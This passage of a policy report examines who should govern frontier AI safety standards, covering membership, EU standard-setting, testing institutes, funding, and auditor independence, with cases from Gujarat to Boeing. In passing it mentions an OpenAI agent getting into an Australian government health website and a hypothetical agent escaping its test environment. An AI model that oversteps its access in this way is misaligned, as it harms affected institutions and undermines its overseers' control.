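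Other organisations have started without a major power and admitted it later. ICAO had operated for more than twenty years and had well-established standards when the Soviet Union joined in 1970. The FATF admitted China in 2007, after reviewing its controls on money laundering. Waiting was less risky in those cases, because Soviet airlines flying at home posed little danger to American passengers, whereas an AI model released in China can be on American computers the same afternoon.

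A state's membership can be limited to some of the body's work. China could have a full vote on how quickly states must report escaped agents, or on which capabilities should trigger an emergency meeting, without access to the details of other states' classified tests. The United States would have to accept the same limits on Chinese tests, so each would still have to trust some of the other's results without being able to check them.

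### Seats for states without frontier developers

Most countries will never have a company that builds frontier models, but their hospitals, banks and power grids can still suffer when a model goes wrong. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, and Australia had no say in how OpenAI had tested the agent. This exposure to harm is the most direct argument for giving such states a vote. When the UN appointed its scientific panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, called for the "fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance".

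At the UN General Assembly in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of bypassing the UN and its panel in a race without ethical boundaries, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Governments that had no part in writing the rules also have less reason to enforce them, and a club would need their help if a developer moved abroad to escape its tests.

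Critics of an open body worry that states with no AI developers could vote for strict limits that wouldn't burden them. Some might trade their votes for aid or cheap chips. Many don't have the staff to judge a technical report, and would probably follow whichever large country they trusted or depended on. Adding a hundred voting states could then do little more than give the United States and China a few extra votes and make meetings much longer.

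The lack of staff is partly fixable. The September statement asks governments to make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and to evaluations they can trust. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that countries should be able to audit models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies. Several smaller states could share one testing institute and one seat, as groups of countries share a director on the IMF's executive board.

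An AI body could also choose members the way ICAO fills its second group of seats, which is based on what states contribute to flying rather than how many large airlines they have. The Netherlands has no frontier developer and little of the world's AI computing power, but the Dutch government decides which countries may buy ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. If votes depended only on models or data centres, the Dutch government would have almost no say, even though it can slow the growth of both.

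## Who writes the technical standards

The states or board members who vote on a safety rule usually don't draft its technical details. For example, a law might require developers to test a model before release to see whether it could carry out a serious cyberattack. That requirement leaves most of the decisions to whoever writes the test.

The drafter has to choose which attacks the test covers. A test built from known software flaws reveals little about whether a model can find new ones. The drafter also has to set a threshold, the score at which a developer must hold the model back or add safeguards. If the test has 100 tasks, science can't settle whether the threshold should be 20 solved tasks or 50, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear in return for a more useful model.

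Whether a model passes can also depend on how the standard treats the margin of error. Suppose a model has to score below 50% to pass, and it solves 45 of 100 tasks. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. The model passes if only its score has to be below 50%, but fails if the whole range does. If it solved 45% of 400 tasks instead, the range would narrow to between 40% and just under 50%, and the model would pass under either rule.

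Even the number of attempts a test allows is a policy choice. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time seems fairly harmless, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so a standard has to define how much variation is acceptable. They also explain that "shall" marks a requirement in a European standard and "should" only a recommendation. A drafter can therefore turn a requirement into a recommendation by changing "shall" to "should".

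### From the AI Act to a European standard

The EU fills in the details of its AI Act in two ways. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice, which covers tests like the one for cyberattacks. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can follow standards written by CEN and CENELEC. These are private organisations made up of the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to Euronews (2025).

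Article 17 of the Act was the first requirement to complete the second route. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which means documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. The convenor of JTC 21's working group on quality management came from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

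A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment. The national standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote. If the draft passes, the Commission checks it against the Act and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission decides whether to withdraw the reference.

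In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text complies with the law. But its officials comment on drafts, and the drafters know that the Commission can refuse to accept the finished standard.

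The Commission used that influence in a dispute over the word "risk". American technology companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet Article 17. The Commission rejected it because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. One expert feared that companies could have weighed harm to people's rights against their own profits. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. A Microsoft employee who had edited the international standard was also JTC 21's editor for its European counterpart.

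The result was a separate European standard, EN 18286. The Commission announced in October 2026 that it had published the standard's reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request.

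### The cost of the delays

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish all the standards by August 2025. That October, they adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote.

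When a draft skips the vote under the faster procedure, comments on it go into the next version of the standard. If a consumer group spotted a serious flaw, the text might therefore take effect before the flaw was fixed. Several members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The shortcut also hasn't ended the delays. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027.

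In July 2026 the EU postponed the legal duties for most high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not automatically postpone the duties again.

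Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying the work to keep standard-setting at the international level. The group offers no proof, and the work would be slow even if everyone wanted to finish, because so many people have to agree on an immature science. But companies that benefit from late rules have little reason to hurry the committee.

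### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Background | People identified | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
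| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. The American representatives came mostly from a few companies, including Microsoft and IBM, which had four each.

The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that a March 2025 questionnaire showed civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts making up more than half of JTC 21. Neither count is very reliable. People who list their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical members. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that outsiders can't see, and its "independent" experts might include consultants with industry clients. The Commission has no official figures, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

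National committees also matter, because they decide how their country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies supplied more than half of the French committee and 30 of the 52 listed members of the Dutch one. In Britain, which still takes part after leaving the EU, two of the 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

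Counting participants may also fail to show who has the most influence. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Drafting often starts with a blank page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. If the group adopts that text as its starting point, everyone else has to argue for changes.

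Four organisations have a legal right to take part on behalf of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they can't vote on the drafts. They still have some influence, since Small Business Standards led the group that wrote the quality management standard and the European trade union confederation leads JTC 21's work on inclusiveness.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that its rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and therefore most of the AI companies whose expertise the committee needed. This is a fair reason not to ban people with conflicts, but it hardly justifies withholding their employers' names.

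The Commission also argued that drafts aren't part of EU law, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing the preparatory documents. On that view, the public enquiry is the only time citizens are entitled to read a standard while they can still influence it. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

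### The code of practice

The EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models much faster, between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

Model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants couldn't attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025 that the developers would therefore do most of the work. The chairs kept responsibility for the text, but the developers had an extra chance to persuade them and could refuse to sign the result.

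The drafters' choices about what to test were political. In the third draft, in March 2025, they moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. The final code requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

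Under the code, companies largely set the threshold themselves. Each developer defines levels of risk for its models, says which ones it considers acceptable, and explains why. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but the code doesn't specify how large. In the example of the 100 tasks, two signatories could treat a score of 45 in opposite ways, although the AI Office could challenge either.

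In August 2025 the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the code adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it complies in some other way.

People also shape a code after it has been drafted. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the code's provisions on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The report recommends what companies should do first and provides a detailed checklist. If the AI Office relies on that checklist, its researchers will have settled points that the drafters left open.

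### The AI Office and its advisers

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, which employs its staff | Evaluates models and enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the Commission |
| AI Board | Each member state, which names one representative for three years, renewable once | Advises, and helps assess codes of practice |
| Scientific panel | The Commission | Advises, and can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model |
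| Advisory forum | The Commission, mostly from companies, civil society and universities | Advises |

Only the AI Office can act against a developer. A member state's representative chairs the AI Board, and the AI Office attends without voting. The Board gives governments a say in how the Act works, but it can't order the AI Office to investigate a model.

The scientific panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They must be independent of AI providers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk to the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

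The panel could be a useful check on an office with few technical staff, particularly if its members spot a danger that officials have missed. But the Commission selects the experts who may have to point out what it has overlooked, and it can ignore them. A rule requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for rejecting an alert would make the experts harder to ignore.

### CAISI and the British institute

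CAISI, the American testing unit, belongs to NIST, a standards agency that doesn't regulate anyone. Its own staff write its guidance, so companies can comment on a draft but have no vote. NIST asked for public input several times on its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), the framework lists qualities that a trustworthy system might have but doesn't point to specific tests for them.

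Companies readily accept that kind of document because it is so hard to fail. NIST can also revise its guidance without asking 34 national bodies. But the guidance has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it.

Britain's AI Security Institute focuses on testing methods. It has published Inspect, a free software tool that developers and other governments can use to run their own evaluations. CAISI and the British institute can influence which dangers companies test for and how they measure them, but neither can impose a threshold.

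### Whether the testers should also regulate

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, wants the British institute to remain a tester, with no regulatory powers. The think tank's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) proposes that Parliament make the British institute an independent body in law, with operational freedom and limited political control. The British institute would develop tests and advise ministers and regulators.

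The reasoning is that developers work with the institute because they trust it as a technical body. An engineer who has found a worrying weakness in an unreleased model might show it to a researcher who can help fix it, but would probably consult a lawyer before showing it to someone who could fine the company. Regulatory work could also crowd out research. The Tony Blair Institute does accept that Britain may eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI.

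The objection is that a tester without powers depends on companies' goodwill. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to government testing. According to press reports the following April, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not let the British institute test new models before release. Access improved later that year, which shows that voluntary cooperation can work, but that the companies decide when it happens.

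Testers' dependence on a company could also affect the results. If a model scores 45% against a threshold of 50%, a tester has to decide whether to call that a pass or report that the true rate could be above 50%. A tester who needs access to the same company's next model in three months has a reason to call it a pass.

The EU's AI Office can both evaluate a model and help punish its developer, so it doesn't have to persuade another agency to take its findings seriously. But developers are more likely to give it carefully prepared answers than candid ones.

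American transport safety offers one way to separate access to information from the power to punish. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena records and testimony. It can't fine an airline or ground a type of aircraft, and can only recommend that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others make changes. Congress has also barred the use of the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being frank.

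An AI testing institute could similarly have a legal right to examine every frontier model before release, while a separate regulator decided what to do about the findings. Companies would still be warier of the institute than of a tester they worked with voluntarily, because the regulator would read its report. But the institute could publish an unwelcome result without losing access to the next model, which seems worth some loss of candour.

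### What each kind of drafter knows

The people who know a technology best often have interests that differ from the public's, while those best placed to speak for the public tend to lack technical knowledge. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) accept this but still favour voluntary standards drafted jointly by companies, experts and civil society. They argue that such groups work faster than governments, draw on more expertise and can write rules that apply across borders. They admit that industry can capture the process, but think that good design and government support can limit this risk.

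For the cyberattack test, a developer's engineers would know which instructions and tools make a model perform best, and what each test costs to run. But they might also propose tasks that their own model handles safely, or a threshold that matches their company's policy.

University researchers and other outside experts are better placed to judge whether a test measures what it is meant to. But they can give too much weight to the danger they study, and some rely on developers for money or access to models.

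Officials know what the law allows and what a court would uphold. But they may prefer requirements that are easy to check, such as writing a risk report, over harder ones about whether the model is safe. A minister who has promised a standard by December may also push them to accept a weak draft.

Public-interest groups can explain who would suffer if a model helped someone attack a hospital, and they are the most likely to ask why the threshold is 50% instead of 20%. But each tends to focus on its own cause, and few can send an engineer to every meeting.

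The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises Yeung and Shaw's argument that the Commission should take charge of standards for digital products that provoke serious political disagreement. The Act already lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in some circumstances, for example if a standard falls short. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to do so yet, although it might if the finished standards proved inadequate.

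Officials wouldn't have to write the whole standard. Technical experts could design the tests and estimate their error, using data from companies, while accountable officials set the threshold in public after hearing from the people at risk. The two jobs overlap, because a technical choice such as the number of attempts can decide whether a model passes. So before officials decide, the experts could publish how each existing model would do under several thresholds, error margins and numbers of attempts.

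## Who pays the body, and who chooses the auditors

A safety threshold protects the public only if the people who test models against it report the scores honestly. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Some of the clearest evidence of how this affects inspection results comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000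 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Esther Duflo co-founded.

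The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

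The old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, missed most violations of the limit for airborne particles. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

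Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants the researchers assigned them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of the cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

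J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms would work in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They tested their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer.

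The experiment is a good reason to distrust any system in which an AI developer picks and pays its own examiner, even if a regulator can ban dishonest examiners. It is weaker evidence that paying examiners from a central pool and assigning them at random would solve the problem for AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams that test the same model for hacking skills may get very different ones because they gave it different tools. Without an agreed method, a regulator couldn't fairly cut an examiner's pay over such a difference.

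There are also far fewer frontier developers than textile mills. With only five companies to audit, random assignment would not even out the differences between auditors, and one developer might get the most lenient auditor by luck. An auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, so assignments would have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex fields such as financial auditing.

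Finally, the plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator. Under the White House Accord, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, so an honest report might have no consequences for the company.

### Five ways to fund a regulator

The same conflict of interest can affect a whole standards body, because someone has to pay its staff. The five bodies below have different funders, and the funder isn't always the one who can cut the budget.

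| Body | Who pays | Amount | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Mostly reactor operators and other licence holders | $971.5 million in fiscal 2026 | Congress |
| FINRA | Mostly brokers | $1.62 billion in expected revenue for 2026 | FINRA's board |
| IAEA | Member states | More than €400 million a year | Member states, by approving less or paying late |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | Up to $10 million in 2024, for its predecessor | Congress |
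| Thomas's proposed SRO | Companies that sell computing power | A percentage of spending on computing | The supervising agency, within limits set by Congress |

American reactor operators pay for most of their own regulation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency must recover about $818.8 million from licence holders and applicants that year. Most of that comes from annual fees. The rest comes from charges for specific jobs, such as reviewing an application, at $337 an hour. Congress has ordered a lower hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors, and an AI regulator could give start-ups a similar discount.

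A power company can't keep running its reactor if it refuses to pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees, so it has little financial power over the NRC. But the NRC still depends on politicians. Congress decides how much it can spend, and the president has influenced what it charges. Following his May 2025 order, the agency is introducing fixed caps on its fees for some reviews, which it expects to make costs predictable and the work more efficient. If a design had unexpected problems, though, reviewers might reach the cap before they finished, which would give the agency a financial reason to stop asking questions.

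FINRA's fees depend mainly on how much a broker earns, how much it trades and how many people it employs. The board approves the budget, and any new or higher fee must also go through the SEC. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) states that the budget assumes no income from fines, and that the board or its finance committee must separately approve any use of money from fines. This is sensible because a regulator that needed fines to pay its staff would have a reason to impose too many.

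FINRA's members have the opposite interest, since they save money when FINRA spends less. The board, where the industry holds nearly half the seats, approved $150 million in rebates to member firms in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also cut budgeted operating expenses by about 10% for 2026. The rebates are defensible, because FINRA took in more than it expected and aims only to break even. But an AI body with a similar board could face pressure to return money it should spend on testing.

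FINRA has about 3,200 member firms, so its budget would barely change if one stopped paying. If five AI developers paid equal shares, the body would lose a fifth of its budget if one refused to pay. FINRA tries to keep at least a year's expenditure in reserve, and an AI body would need a reserve even more.

Member states fund the IAEA's regular budget, and rich countries pay more. The United States pays about a quarter, which gives it influence beyond its single vote on the Board. In 1982, after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, the United States suspended its participation and withheld part of its contribution. It returned the following year. An AI agency funded the same way would depend heavily on the United States and China, the two countries whose companies it would most need to inspect.

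CAISI's budget comes from taxpayers, so no developer can threaten to withhold it. But Congress can change the amount every year, and companies can lobby Congress. In 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the full amount would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers.

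Thomas expects companies that sell computing power to pass his levy on to their customers. Someone who ran a foreign or open-weight model on American servers would then contribute too, and no single developer would provide enough of the budget to have much influence. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. If customers spent $200 billion a year and the limits were 0.05% and 0.2%, the body would get between $100 million and $400 million a year, so a hostile supervising agency could shrink the budget but couldn't close the body down.

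The minimum is the most useful part of this plan, because none of the other four bodies has one. But the law would also need to count computing that companies provide for themselves. Otherwise Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power, would pay the charge on its training runs, while Google, which trains models in its own data centres, wouldn't.

### Keeping company money out of the standards

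In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues proposed stricter limits on company money, with the work split into three separately funded parts. Only neutral, non-industry money could pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest organisations would use those tools to test the models, which would make their results easier to compare.

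They would also have each developer promise, in a single agreement, several years of funding and of access to its models, including models it uses only internally. The developer couldn't then keep paying, and taking credit for it, while quietly denying access to testers who had published a bad result. Without a law behind the agreement, however, a developer could still break both promises at once.

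The main objection is that only the AI companies can afford the people and computers this work needs. By Thomas's figure, paying 50 good engineers would cost about $50 million a year, and they would also need a lot of computing power to test the largest models. Neutral money on that scale is hard to find outside government. Even some charitable money would break a strict neutrality rule. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth, for example, comes largely from its stake in OpenAI.

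Nguyen and colleagues would ease the shortage of experts by having companies lend engineers to build the shared tools. Scholarships in return for public service would train new evaluators. American intelligence agencies already offer such scholarships to compete with private salaries. Conflict-of-interest rules would discourage people from treating evaluation as a stepping stone to a job at a frontier company. Producing experienced staff this way would take years, so many of the early evaluators would still come from the companies.

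The objection is also weaker for writing standards than for testing. A few dozen well-paid specialists could draft a specification without large computers, and Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire that many with public money. For testing, developers can provide computing power without paying the testers' salaries. METR, for example, has received free model access and computing credits from AI companies but has said it doesn't take payment from them for its evaluations.

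A complete ban on industry money may be stricter than necessary, because AI companies can't withhold a compulsory levy to punish the body for a standard they dislike. Voluntary donations from the same companies would be much riskier, since the body's staff would know that next year's donations depended on keeping the donors happy.

### Auditing after Enron

The United States had a chance to change who hires auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts from investors. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both sources of income in a serious dispute over the accounts.

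In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. But each company still pays its own auditor, and a committee of directors independent of management chooses it. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

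In 2024, PCAOB inspectors concluded that 39% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high for a profession that has been inspected for more than twenty years.

KPMG, a large audit firm, hired people from the PCAOB, and former PCAOB staff then passed on confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG used the lists to revise its files, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. Surprise checks are among the best features of the Gujarat system, and the KPMG case shows how easily they can be undermined when an inspector's staff move to the firms it inspects. An AI body with secret tests would need strict rules about when its staff could join a developer.

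Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so they can't cut off its funding. The board is much less protected from the government. The SEC appoints the board's five members, after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve, and approves its budget. The members were originally very hard to remove, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

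The SEC has often replaced the PCAOB's leaders after a change of president. Jay Clayton, who now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, replaced the whole board in 2017 when he ran the SEC. His successors removed one chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members, who together make up most of the board.

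An AI safety standards body could register auditors and recheck their work without doing every audit itself, which would suit a government with few experts. But an administration that wanted to go easy on developers could appoint people who would inspect the auditors less closely.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. From 2009, Boeing could choose the employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid their salaries, and they answered to Boeing managers.

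The FAA delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX in this way. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA depended on Boeing for information as well as staff, and the company later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

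Some employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had felt the conflict before the crashes. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later disclosed, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this work, and a manufacturer can face fines if its supervisors interfere. The Act also limits delegation of some critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions behind them.

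But Boeing still employs these engineers. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had made retaliation against them harder, but that managers could still influence their pay and their chances of being furloughed.

An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would be tempted to delegate in the same way, because developers' engineers already know the models and have the computers. The safety officers in Thomas's plan would be in a similar position to Boeing's engineers, since an SRO would license them but their employers would pay them. The 2020 reform suggests one useful limit. A regulator could let a developer's staff repeat routine tests, but do the testing itself the first time a model showed a new dangerous ability.

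### Who would approve AI auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It found that governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where an accident could be severe, the information was sensitive and safety claims were expensive to check.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that government staff be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's security and management, or run tests that involve only sending a model questions and reading its answers. The researchers estimate that the public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Their study describes how existing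 systems divide the work but didn't measure which were most effective.

They also compare ways of choosing a private auditor. An auditor that the company selects can start quickly, but has a reason to be lenient so that the company will hire it again. An auditor that a public body appoints has a reason to do good work, because that body decides whether to reappoint it. However, public tendering is slow, which could be a serious problem if a developer planned to release a model in a month.

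California's legislators have considered several versions of the first approach. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have decided whether to seek a certificate and from which organisation, and a certificate would have helped protect them in lawsuits over harm their models caused.

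AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have enrolled with a state agency, which would have published their details and given people a way to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify a bad auditor, but in Gujarat, where the regulator already certified auditors and could ban them, auditors still commonly filed false reports. California has since enacted its framework for independent verification of AI safety, so who chooses the verifier is now a practical question there.

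*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a fuller case for letting developers choose their auditors. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers as whole companies, instead of certifying individual models. These bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. A developer that joined the scheme and met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

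Competition has an advantage while nobody knows the best way to check a frontier developer. One body might rely on surprise tests and another on constant monitoring, and after a few years the government could compare the results. A single regulator that chose the wrong method might take much longer to notice.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. Certification would also be valuable to them, because a person harmed by someone's misuse of a certified model might no longer be able to sue the developer. Ball acknowledges the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. One way to discourage it would be to cancel the legal protection of every developer certified by a body that the government found negligent. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for passing everyone.

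Competing auditors would still need some common methods. In 2024, David Manheim and several co-authors proposed a permanent AI audit standards board to write those methods and keep them up to date. They worried that one-off standards would multiply, contradict one another and be ignored. Such a board could also make Gujarat-style rechecks possible, because two teams using the same method would get comparable results.

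SAFA plans to accredit auditors too. This would be quicker than waiting for legislation, but SAFA's founders would be among the auditors' most important customers. An auditor that gave OpenAI a damning report might have to ask a body OpenAI helped found to renew its accreditation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has given outsiders their closest look yet at these problems inside an AI company. In September 2026, after Anthropic had announced a similar programme, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. In November OpenAI named its "embedded assessors", staff from four AI safety and research organisations who get access to some internal models, training processes and employees.

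Several researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that one of the four, Apollo Research, described a list of employees OpenAI had approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

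That rule could keep the assessors from hearing about the most serious problems. Suppose an engineer discovers that a manager has ignored a warning about an agent escaping its test environment. If the engineer isn't on the list, an assessor can't discuss the warning in any detail without telling the company first, so the engineer might reasonably decide to say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Companies have legitimate reasons to limit assessors' access, which could expose trade secrets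 and private information about staff.

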